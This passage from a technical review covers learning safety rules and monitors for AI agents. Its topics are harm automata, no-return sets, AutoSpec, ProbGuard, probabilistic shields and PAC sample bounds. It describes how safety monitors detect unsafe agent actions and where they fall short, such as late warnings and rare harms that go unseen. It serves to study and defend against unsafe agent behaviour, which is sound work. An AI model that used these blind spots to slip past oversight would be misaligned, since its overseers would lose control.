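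The teacher could also give hints, either general ("something required is missing") or specific ("every pickup must be followed by a delivery"). The learner used these either to decide which rival formulas to consider first or to exclude formulas that did not match. When used to exclude formulas, correct general hints reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 on arbitrary traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments, but incorrect ones cut the success rate to 74 of 100 and 43 of 80 runs. Incorrect hints did not harm the thorough version when the learner used them only for ordering. For a safety rule, ordering seems the better use of hints, since excluding formulas saves only about two labels.

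Unlike a person, the simulated teacher in these experiments has a definite answer even for sequences that seem meaningless, and it makes no mistakes. The learner discards every formula that contradicts a label, so if a person marked "bed" as safe by mistake, it would discard the correct rule and no later answer could bring it back. Roy and Huang also told the learner the size of the target to within one symbol, which a real user would not know. They leave experiments with people and with incorrect labels to future work, so the low number of questions is encouraging but is little evidence yet of how a tired reviewer would do.

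### Revising rules for language-model agents

Many deployed agents already have hand-written safety rules. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises such rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules combine *predicates*, small programs that test a single event, for example to check whether a command is destructive. A rule fires when its condition is true of an event, and a run counts as unsafe if any rule fires.

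AutoSpec repeats four steps. First, it applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the mistakes. An inductive logic programming solver then looks for the simplest combination of predicates that covers the unsafe runs the rules missed and none of the safe runs they flagged. AutoSpec uses those predicates to propose edits, which can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule. Finally, it tests the proposals on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves the score.

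One of the paper's examples is close to the file agent. The original rule blocks every destructive command. Because it also blocks harmless deletions of temporary files, AutoSpec adds an exception:

destructive command ∧ ¬temporary file

If this still misses deletions made through a particular Python function, AutoSpec adds a second rule for that function.

The data consisted of 191 runs of agents executing code (91 unsafe) and 100 runs of simulated household robots (52 unsafe). The table shows how many safe runs each method flagged and how many unsafe runs it missed.

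| Method | Code: false alarms | Code: missed | Robots: false alarms | Robots: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Language model shown five examples of each class | 0 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Random edits | 32 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The expert rules were too strict for code and too lax for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both. However, these counts can't all come from one fair test. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on held-out runs, but for code the other methods' figures imply 38 unsafe runs and AutoSpec's imply 48, while the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. AutoSpec's F1 scores in this comparison, 0.98 and 0.93, are also the same as those the paper reports for the runs used to refine the rules. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with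 the share of unsafe runs caught, and 1 is perfect.)

A separate experiment is a better guide. AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the runs and, when tested on the other 30%, scored 0.957 on code and 0.842 on robots. The robot rules caught 89% of the unsafe runs, and 80% of their alarms were correct. Those are good results for readable rules, but the test sets contained only about 57 and 30 runs. The safe code runs may also have been unusually easy to classify, because a language model wrote them with instructions to resemble the unsafe ones without triggering the security predicates.

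AutoSpec's rules also do not represent the order of events, so a rule that tests only the delete command cannot distinguish "ebd" from "bed". Ma and colleagues point out that a predicate can take history into account, and one that tests whether the newest edit lacks a backup would solve the file agent's problem. But whoever writes that predicate must already know most of the rule, namely that edits and backups matter.

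## The harmful event, the point of no return and the risk of reaching it

A harm automaton classifies what has already happened, which can be too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s towards a wall, on a road too narrow to steer around it. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs v²/16 = 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything, but a crash is certain. At 60 metres, the driver can still stop, and the outcome depends on whether they are watching the road.

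Researchers have learned three different things from trajectories and called each of them a safety model or a constraint.

| Object | For the car | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set: harm has happened | touching the wall | what counts as harm |
| No-return set: nothing the agent does can prevent harm | closer than v²/16 metres | also the brakes and the road |
| Risk: the probability of harm if the agent carries on as it does now | the chance of a crash from here | also the driver's habits |

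A situation in the no-return set need not be a harmful prefix. At 24 metres the car has not broken the rule "never hit the wall", and one can write down a continuation in which it stops before the wall, even though the brakes can't stop it in time.

For the file agent, the no-return set is normally the same as the failure set, because the agent can always decide not to delete. But suppose another program deletes all working copies at midnight and a backup takes ten minutes. An edit that still has no backup at 23:55 will be lost whatever the agent does. A faster backup would shrink the no-return set without changing the rule.

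The no-return set and the risk can both be defined using a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A policy is a way of choosing actions. Gross et al. (2026) note in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* that fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has only probabilities of moving between states. The risk at a state is the probability of harm from there in the chain for the agent's actual policy. The no-return set contains the states from which the probability of harm is 1 under every policy.

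### What safe demonstrations can reveal

Inverse constraint learning might seem to recover the failure set from safe demonstrations. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that it recovers the no-return set, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. They begin with what demonstrations can distinguish:

1. The no-return set contains the failure set, so a driver who stays out of the no-return set never crashes.
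2. From anywhere in the no-return set, every way of driving ends in a crash. A driver who never crashes therefore never enters it.
3. The constraints "never touch the wall" and "never enter the no-return set" thus permit exactly the same ways of driving, and the best way of driving is the same under both.

We therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two constraints the expert had in mind. Which one a learner returns may still depend on how it compares them. Maximum-likelihood constraint inference, for example, compares constraints by the trajectories they rule out. If trajectories run long enough for a doomed car to reach the wall, both constraints rule out the same trajectories and so have the same likelihood.

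Qadri and colleagues then prove that one kind of learner returns the larger set. Their proof adds three premises:

4. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it sometimes visits every situation outside the no-return set.
5. The learner first trains a simulated driver with the same bonus and no constraint. This driver visits every situation, including the wall.
6. A perfect classifier then compares how often the two drivers visit each situation s, and gives it the score c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)), where ρ is the frequency of visits.

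If the simulated driver spends 2% of its time in a situation and the expert spends 1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The score is infinite in situations the expert never enters, because the denominator is zero. Under the earlier premises, this happens in the no-return set and nowhere else.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If no task ever takes the expert to a safe car park, the score there is infinite too. Qadri and colleagues accept that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks. The second premise also needs care, because their formal definition assumes that disturbances such as wind are as bad as possible. The set therefore includes situations that a driver with ordinary luck would escape, and safe demonstrations may pass through some of them.

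They tested the result on a simulated car with a position and a heading, which had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. Without control input, the car moved forward at 0.6 units per second, and disturbances could push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, and a less agile one by 0.7. Much of the difference between the two comes from these limits. When a car faces the obstacle and is pushed from behind at 0.6, the agile version can still back away at 0.3, while the less agile one moves forward at 0.5 even if it slows as much as it can.

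The researchers learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations with different start and goal points, and computed the true no-return sets with a numerical solver. The learned constraint was larger for the less agile car, as predicted, and in plots both constraints resembled the computed sets. For the agile car, the no-return set was close to the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this explains why the distinction between the two is easy to miss, since earlier work often used agile systems. The evidence for a close match is mostly visual, because the accuracy scores, according to their caption, compare the learned constraint with the obstacle and not with the no-return set. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the limited number of tasks.

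### Using the constraint on another vehicle

*Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) derives the braking distance as v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Halving the friction doubles the distance, so a constraint learned on a dry road is wrong on a wet one, even with the wall in the same place.

Qadri and colleagues point out that a constraint learned from a less agile vehicle makes a more agile one too cautious. Suppose a lorry can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A car that obeyed the lorry's constraint could drive at no more than 18 metres per second when 40 metres from the wall, although 25 would be safe for the car.

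They also say that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle makes a less agile one too cautious, but this seems wrong. The less agile vehicle has the larger no-return set, so if it stays out of that set, as it must to be safe, it also stays out of the smaller one. A lorry that plans to avoid the car's no-return set must start braking at 50 metres, just as it would to avoid the wall.

This holds only if the lorry plans ahead. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, the lorry can no longer stop, but a monitor that only checks whether it is now inside the car's no-return set would give no warning. So the same constraint can be adequate for training a new agent but dangerous as a last-moment alarm.

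The learned constraint is also hard to read as a rule. It forbids 20 metres per second at a distance of 24 metres but permits 10 metres per second at the same distance, and it contains no reference to a wall. To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose learning constraints from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the situations that all of them forbid. With the car and the lorry, this would return the car's no-return set, so the method needs at least one very agile demonstrator. They also suggest learning constraints over features that do not depend on the dynamics. Events such as "collision" or "delete" may be such features, which is a reason to learn harm automata over events.

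For some purposes, an engineer wants the no-return set itself. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Qadri and colleagues' result to train a safety filter, which corrects a controller's actions before they lead to unavoidable failure.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, take the opposite route for language-model agents. People specify the failure set, and reinforcement learning estimates the no-return set from it. Let ℓ(s) be the margin of safety in state s, negative if harm has happened. The value of a situation is

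V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s)),

the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe. Suppose a shopping agent must keep a bank balance above 800 dollars. With 1,000 dollars in the account, the present margin is 200. If the agent has just placed an order for 300 dollars that it can't cancel, and no income is due before the payment, V is −100. A guardrail that estimates the value of each proposed action could replace the order with a safer action before the agent places it. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, Pandya and colleagues found that guardrails trained on such consequences detected danger more accurately than guardrails trained on labels for text. A person can read the failure set, and the program can estimate a new no-return set if the dynamics change.

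### Estimating the risk from traces

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) also lets people specify what is harmful, but it estimates how likely the agent is to reach a harmful state. An expert first chooses predicates that test the current situation. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, these are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.

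ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%. For states with few records, the method can add one imaginary observation of every transition that the expert considers possible. The result is a Markov chain. A model checker, a program that computes properties of such models, finds the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes.

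The file agent shows how the calculation works. Suppose that at each step in "unsaved" it backs up with probability 0.45, deletes with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays there. In "saved" it makes an edit with probability 0.3, finishes the job with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays. The risks r satisfy

r_unsaved = 0.5 r_unsaved + 0.45 r_saved + 0.05
r_saved = 0.3 r_unsaved + 0.5 r_saved

which gives 22% in "unsaved" and 13% in "saved". The probabilities of staying safe are therefore 78% and 87%. With θ = 0.7 the monitor never intervenes before the harm, with θ = 0.8 it intervenes after every edit, and with θ = 0.9 it intervenes before the agent has done anything. A model with so few states gives a monitor very few moments to choose from.

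Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard on the driving system Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written logic. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of seeing a yellow light. For these they wrote an automaton that counts down and enters a violation state if time runs out, and ran it alongside the learned chain. They learned each chain from 30 runs, far fewer than their formal accuracy guarantee requires. The table shows how many seconds before each violation the warnings came. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed are to breaking a rule.

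| Rule broken | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light (1) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Stop at a red light (2) | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop at a red light (3) | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Avoid collisions (1) | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Avoid collisions (2) | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
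| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 100% | not given |

The 15.84-second warning without false alarms is the best of seven cases, and three of the others gave less than a second of warning. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, has little practical value because it comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.5 the false-alarm rate was already 75%. REDriver's strictest setting warned earlier in three cases, and later in two, than ProbGuard did at its setting without false alarms. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, the comparison does not show which monitor is better.

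A very late warning can also come after the point of no return. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that puts obstacles in the path of simulated cars, calls a collision unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² prevents it. With half a second's notice, collisions were unavoidable in 22% of the cases in one dataset and 28% in another. With the longer notice periods it tested, none were. A correct warning 0.34 seconds ahead may therefore come too late to help.

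The second test used simulated household tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a much older model than today's. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning with the rule and the predicted risk to its prompt.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
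| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% relative to the agent without a monitor, and kept 80.4% of its completed tasks. Even so, about one run in seven was still unsafe, and the agent completed fewer than half its tasks. Stopping the agent at θ = 0.5 led to more unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks than warning it did. The experiment did not include an agent that received a safety reminder at every step regardless of the predicted risk, so some of the improvement may come from the reminder itself.

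The hand-made predicates probably matter a great deal. Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard for general language-model agents without them, using the agent's latest activity as the state. This version predicted failed tasks with AUROC scores of 0.53 to 0.72, on average 17.6 points below their own state machine. Tool-using agents could also have predicates, such as "authenticated" and "budget exceeded", which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives as examples, but someone has to choose the right ones. With only the predicates "there has been an edit" and "there has been a backup", the traces "eb" (edit, then backup) and "be" (backup, then edit) lead to the same state, so the model assigns both the same risk.

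Wang and Wei acknowledge this danger. A Markov chain assumes that the present state contains everything relevant about the past, and their statistical guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits similar chains to language-model agents and tests the Markov assumption on the traces before relying on the chains' probabilities.

### Blocking actions with a learned model

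The grid-world system of Tappler and colleagues is an earlier example of a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. After every 1,000 training episodes, they learned an MDP from all the traces so far and built a new shield from it. For each action, the shield calculated the probability of avoiding a pit over the next two steps if the agent made the best possible choices after that action. It blocked any action whose probability was less than 95% of the highest among the available actions.

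A shield estimates how safe the agent could still be, while ProbGuard estimates how safe it will be if it behaves as before. The shield's estimate is therefore closer to the no-return set, but with probabilities instead of certainty. A shield can let a careless agent continue as long as a safe course of action remains.

The results on 24 slippery grid worlds were mixed. In the largest world with walls, all shielded agents learned to reach the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still reached it inconsistently after 30,000. The shield made almost no difference in the smallest worlds or in a family of worlds with slippery shortcuts. It helped most when the learned model was much smaller than the environment. The agent had to fall into some pits before the model could include them. During training, the shield treated actions with unknown effects as harmless so that the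 agent could explore. Tappler and colleagues recommend treating them as harmful after training.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of this approach by replacing each estimated probability with a range that very likely contains the true value. It builds the shield for the worst case within those ranges, and combines the model with a DFA for the harmful prefixes so that the rule can depend on the order of events. With few samples, shields based on single estimates often failed to keep the agent as safe as required. Shields based on ranges met the requirement, but the agent earned less reward, and with very little data the researchers sometimes could not build a shield. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than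 the experiment.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, updated the shield during training and studied how far ahead it must look. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe, but the agent's reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. They also let the agent bypass the shield whenever it explored at random, on about 5% of its steps, because a cautious shield could otherwise prevent it from ever learning that an action was safe.

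### Comparing each object with a written rule

An auditor can compare a failure set directly with a written rule, since both define what counts as harm. The same is true of a harm automaton when harm depends on the order of events. If the rule forbids deleting an edit without a backup and the automaton permits "bed", one of them is wrong, regardless of which agent produced the records. The failure set is therefore the right object to use for setting rules and investigating incidents.

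The no-return set is useful for deciding the last moment to intervene, but checking it requires knowing the dynamics as well as the rule. Suppose a learned constraint forbids driving at 20 metres per second when 40 metres from the wall. The demonstrator may have driven a lorry, which takes longer to stop, or may never have had a reason to go that fast there. An auditor who knows the rule and the brakes can calculate the no-return set and compare it with the learned constraint.

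A risk estimate helps people choose which runs to watch. A written rule can set a limit on the risk, but it cannot confirm that an estimate of 22% is correct. To check that, the auditor needs to collect many situations with an estimate of about 22%, let the agent continue from each in a sandbox, and count how many end in harm. A new version of the agent would need a new count, even if the rule stayed the same.

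## How many trajectories are needed

A learner can fit every trace and still return the wrong rule, as happened with the file agent's four traces. Each additional labelled trace has some chance of exposing such a mistake, and a short calculation gives the number needed.

### A bound from counting machines

Suppose the labels are correct, the true rule is one of N candidate machines, and the labeled runs are independent samples of the agent's normal behavior. The learner returns any candidate that fits every labeled run. A candidate is bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of the runs the agent normally produces.

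1. A bad candidate classifies a random run correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits m runs with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most N bad candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all m runs is below N · e^(−εm).
3. That probability is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many runs, the learner's machine has an error of at most ε, except with probability δ. Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee, usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), in 1984.

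A harm automaton with n states and k events has one state fixed as the start and another as the harm state, and no event leads out of the harm state. Each of the other n − 1 states has k transitions, each with n possible destinations, so the number of these automata, N, is at most n^(k(n−1)). The table uses 5% for both ε and δ.

| Machine | Candidates | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 4 events (the file agent) | 3⁸ = 6,561 | 236 |
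| 20 states, 10 events | 20¹⁹⁰ | about 11,400 |
| 20 states, 30 events | 20⁵⁷⁰ | about 34,000 |

Testing a single machine chosen in advance would take only 60 runs. The file agent example needs another 176 because the machine is chosen after seeing the data. The number of extra runs grows with the logarithm of N, so an exact count of the candidates hardly matters. Many of the 6,561 transition tables describe the same rule, but counting each of the 4,737 different rules once lowers the requirement only from 236 runs to 230.

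*Automata Cascades* (2022) cites a 1997 theorem by Ishigami and Tani that, for DFAs in general, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to k · n · log n. The counting bound grows at the same rate, so a learner that must handle every possible distribution of runs could improve on it by at most a constant factor. A smaller alphabet reduces the number of examples needed, as the second and third rows show, provided the rule can still be expressed with the remaining events.

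The bound counts runs rather than steps because the steps within a run are not independent, so a run of 300 steps counts once. But if each record shows when harm first occurred, the learner can require the automaton to give the right verdict after every event. With the same number of runs, the bound then limits the share of runs on which the automaton is ever wrong.

### When harm is rare

If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a machine that forbids nothing has an error of 0.1%, far below the 5% that the guarantee allows. The learner may well return that machine, since there is a 79% chance that a sample of 236 runs contains no harmful run.

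If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the engineer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful run, and one is rarely enough to determine the rule. For a machine to catch 95% of harmful runs, its overall error must be at most five in a million. At that error, the bound gives a sample size of about 2.4 million runs, even for the three-state file agent.

Kearns and Valiant note in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a learner can ignore extremely unlikely examples because they add so little to the error. That is reasonable if all mistakes are about equally bad, but some mistakes cause much more harm than others.

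Under their definition of learning, the learner draws positive and negative examples from two separate sources, and its error must be below ε on each. This rules out a machine that forbids nothing, because it is wrong about every harmful run. The counting argument still works, since a bad candidate must be bad on at least one source. For the file agent, 236 harmful runs and 236 safe ones are enough. The two error limits can also differ. To miss at most 1% of harmful runs and wrongly flag at most 5% of safe ones, the engineer needs 1,179 harmful runs and 236 safe ones.

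Kearns and Valiant cite a proof that the two definitions agree on what is learnable in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But collecting enough harmful runs can still take a long time. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, an ordinary log needs about 2.4 million runs to include 236 harmful ones.

So it makes sense to produce harmful runs on purpose, in a sandbox with dummy files. If a script replays eight random events from the file agent's alphabet, about 48% of the resulting traces destroy an edit, so a few hundred replays supply plenty of both harmful and harmless traces. But the guarantee then covers random traces instead of the agent's real ones. There are 65,536 traces of eight events, so a machine that is wrong on 5% of them is wrong on about 3,300. If the agent mostly repeats a few dozen routines, nearly all the traces it produces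 might be among those 3,300.

Runs are more realistic when the agent itself does jobs that tempt it to break the rule, but the mix of harms then depends on who designs the jobs. Suppose 98% of the harmful runs delete a document that never had a backup, and 2% delete an edit made after a backup. If no safe run deletes an untouched document, the rule "never delete before the first backup" is wrong on only 2% of the harmful runs and none of the safe ones, so it passes both 5% limits. Sampling each type of harm separately and setting a limit for each is safer when the engineer can list the types.

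### Finding a machine that fits

The bound applies to any learner that finds a machine fitting the runs, but it doesn't limit how long the search takes. For the file agent, a computer can check all 6,561 candidates against 236 runs in about 1.5 million steps, which is almost instant. With 20 states and 30 events, the number of candidates has 742 digits, so checking them all is impractical.

E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin each showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard. A fast method that worked in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a short proof by Zhang (2020) that shows why the problem is hard. With a small change, the proof also works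 for harm automata.

Deciding whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring regions of a map different colours is an NP-complete problem, and it can be restated as fitting a machine to traces. Each region and each border becomes an event. For neighbours A and B with border x, the records label "A", "B" and "Bx" as safe and "Ax" as harmful, so the histories "A" and "B" need different states. A machine with three safe states and a harm state fits all the records exactly when three colours are enough, because the state reached after a region's event acts as its colour. No trace has more than two events, so the difficulty comes from deciding which histories can share a state.

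Accepting a DFA somewhat larger than necessary does not help in general. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fitting DFA whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest, such as m¹⁰ states when the smallest has m. Dumitru and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Chalermsook and others that relates this excess in size to the size of the sample. In the worst case, a fast algorithm can guarantee hardly anything better than the prefix tree with which state merging begins.

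An oversized machine also takes more data to learn. If 20 states would be enough but the learner is only guaranteed to find a machine with at most 60, the candidates include all 60-state machines, and with 30 events the bound rises from 34,000 runs to 145,000. The prefix tree grows with every new trace, so there are never enough runs to meet its bound.

Kearns and Valiant showed that learning DFAs remains hard even if the learner can return something other than a DFA. In their argument, the learner is an eavesdropper. Anyone can encrypt messages with a public key, so an eavesdropper can collect any number of encrypted messages together with their contents, which are labelled examples of decryption. For someone who holds the secret key, decryption is simple enough for a DFA of moderate size, once the examples are written in a suitable form. An algorithm that could learn all such DFAs from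 examples could therefore learn to decrypt messages without the key.

Predicting labels even slightly better than guessing would make it possible to break the RSA cryptosystem, recognise quadratic residues (numbers that are squares in modular arithmetic) and factor a class of large numbers called Blum integers. The result holds for any learned model that a computer can evaluate quickly, including neural networks.

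These results also apply to harm automata. We can turn any DFA into a harm automaton by adding one event that leads to harm from the accepting states and to a safe state from the others. A trace followed by this event is then harmful exactly when the original DFA accepts the trace, so a fast learner for all harm automata would also be a fast learner for all DFAs.

These results concern the hardest cases as machines grow. Yoav Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that typical machines, whose states are labeled by coin flips, can be learned efficiently from random walks. For DFAs whose transitions are also random, *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) describes proving hardness under arbitrary distributions as an open problem. Safety rules, such as one about backups, are neither random nor built to hide a secret key, so we can't predict from either kind of result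 how hard they are to learn.

### Two developments in 2026

Labels at every step of a run sometimes make it easier to find the smallest DFA. Zhang found a condition under which a fast algorithm can find it from such data, but showed that the problem stays NP-hard without that condition. Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete even when the data are all the prefixes of one string over two events.

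The proof joins many short tests into a single long run. Between the tests, one event repeats so many times that a small machine can fit the labels only by returning to the same state each time. One long, fully labelled session can thus be as hard to learn from as many separate ones. With several such runs, even an approximately smallest machine is hard to find, but whether this is also true for a single run is an open question.

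The single-run proof needs labels that can switch back and forth, such as "there is an unsaved edit". A harm label changes at most once in a run, so the proof does not directly cover a log that records only harm.

The other development concerns the assumptions behind Kearns and Valiant's theorem. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought, while RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who advises people to assume that RSA is affected too.

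The theorem does not rely on elliptic curves. A practical weakness in RSA would not necessarily undermine it either, because the theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time attack exists. A fast factoring method would remove all three of its assumptions but would not provide a way to learn DFAs. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) gives separate evidence that learning DFAs is hard, based on an assumption about simple functions whose output looks random. Its result applies even to uniformly random strings, which settled a question Pitt posed in 1989. The case for hardness is therefore much the same as it was before December, unless the undisclosed findings are broader than the statement suggests.

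### Why questions make it easier

L\* avoids the map-colouring puzzle because it can query missing labels. In the map example, the records contain no direct comparison between regions that don't share a border, so the learner must work out which of those regions can share a state without causing a conflict elsewhere. With membership queries, it can get the label for every region's event followed by every border's event. It then only has to group the histories that match on all the continuations tested.

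The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a bound for a version of L\* that uses each counterexample efficiently. Suppose the current machine has only a start state and the teacher returns the counterexample "ed". The machine treats "e" like the empty trace, so the learner removes "e" and asks about "d" alone. The verdict changes from harmful to safe, so "e" needs its own state, and "d" is the continuation that separates it from the start. For a longer counterexample, the learner replaces beginnings of different lengths in this way, using binary search to find where the verdict changes.

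Each counterexample adds at least one state. For a smallest DFA with m states, k events and counterexamples of at most n events, the learner therefore needs at most m equivalence queries and

m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n

membership queries. For the file agent, this allows 48 membership queries, about twice the 23 that L\* asked in the worked example. No method that relies on yes-or-no questions could guarantee fewer than 13, because each answer at best halves the 4,737 possible rules. For 20 states, 30 events and counterexamples of up to 1,000 events, the limit is about 12,600 membership queries. That is fewer than the 34,000 random runs in the passive bound, and the resulting machine is exactly right.

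These figures assume a teacher who can answer equivalence queries. Angluin compared such queries with PAC learning in 1988, and random tests can replace them if the learner accepts a small error. If the learner needs at most 20 equivalence queries, replacing each with 120 random runs keeps both the error and the total chance of failure at 5% and adds at most 2,400 runs. Kearns and Valiant point out that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, membership queries therefore provably let a learner learn automata that it can't learn efficiently from random examples alone.

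Rare harm is still hard to find with random tests. Each equivalence query needs about 60,000 runs to detect a mistake that affects one run in 10,000. Membership queries alone may not find rare harm either. If harm occurs only when a run begins with one particular sequence of ten events, a machine with 12 states can express the rule. But with four possible events there are 1,048,576 sequences of ten events, and each answer of "safe" eliminates only one.

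One incident report can replace all that searching. For the file agent, L\* needed only the counterexample "ed" to find the rest of the rule through queries. Roy and Huang's formula learner also benefits from choosing its queries. It needed fewer than seven on average beyond its ten initial traces, but its final check uses random tests, which can also miss rare harms.

### Characteristic samples and real logs

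A passive learner can also succeed quickly if it happens to receive the right traces. A *characteristic sample* for a rule and an algorithm is a set of labelled traces from which the algorithm returns exactly that rule, even when any number of other correctly labelled traces are added. Dumitru and colleagues note that several polynomial-time algorithms, including state merging, find the smallest DFA when the data contain such a sample. The hardness results still hold because they concern samples without this property.

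For the file agent, state merging lacked only two traces, "d" as safe and "eed" as harmful. With these added to the original four, RPNI returns the right rule however it orders the events, as long as it tries the start state first and is told that harm is permanent.

Six traces are far fewer than 236, but choosing them requires knowing the rule. A sample that works for every rule of a given size must be much larger. One option is to label all traces up to a certain length, as in conformance testing. For rules with three states and four events, this took 341 traces, but for rules with 20 states and 30 events, it would take all traces of up to 38 events, or about 10⁵⁶.

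Real learners usually fall between these extremes. In the Abbadingo competition, evidence-driven merging learned a 512-state machine to at least 99% accuracy from 60,000 strings, while the counting bound is more than 400,000. The bound covers the worst distribution and the worst choice among the machines that fit the data, whereas the competition used random machines and random strings.

Cho and colleagues studied how their machines of agents' habits change as traces are added. Their method gives each type of activity one state, so the data only had to reveal which transitions exist. If there are r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then ln(r/δ)/p runs reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. They also measured the effect of runs that are not independent, which raised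 the number needed by about 11% on average. (Wang, Wei and colleagues give a comparable analysis for the probabilities in ProbGuard's Markov chain.)

After the first few hundred traces from that coding agent, the machine could follow almost every event in new runs, but it kept gaining states as rare commands appeared, until it had 25. An engineer who tracked only the share of events it could follow would have stopped collecting traces too early to see those commands. Missing them may not matter much when describing the agent's habits, but a harmful sequence could easily involve one.

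The number of states RPNI produced varied by 2–10% between random splits of the data, while Cho and colleagues' method always produced the same number. When they used RPNI's states to predict the next event, they got 3.40 bits per event, which was worse than the 2.44 they got from overall frequencies. RPNI had spread the data over so many states that most of them had few observations.

RPNI ran out of time after two minutes on seven of the eight datasets in the main comparison, so many of its states may be ones it had not yet merged. It also received no negative examples, which determine which states must stay separate. These results therefore don't show that state merging needs impossibly large logs to learn a harm rule.

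An engineer can use the formula for revealing transitions to estimate roughly how long it would take to collect a characteristic sample. Suppose the file agent's six traces all turn up in its ordinary work, the rarest in one run in 10,000. With δ = 0.05, collecting all six would take about 48,000 runs. An engineer who suspects that a second edit matters could instead test "eed" in a sandbox in a few seconds.

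## What errors in labels and events do to the learned rule

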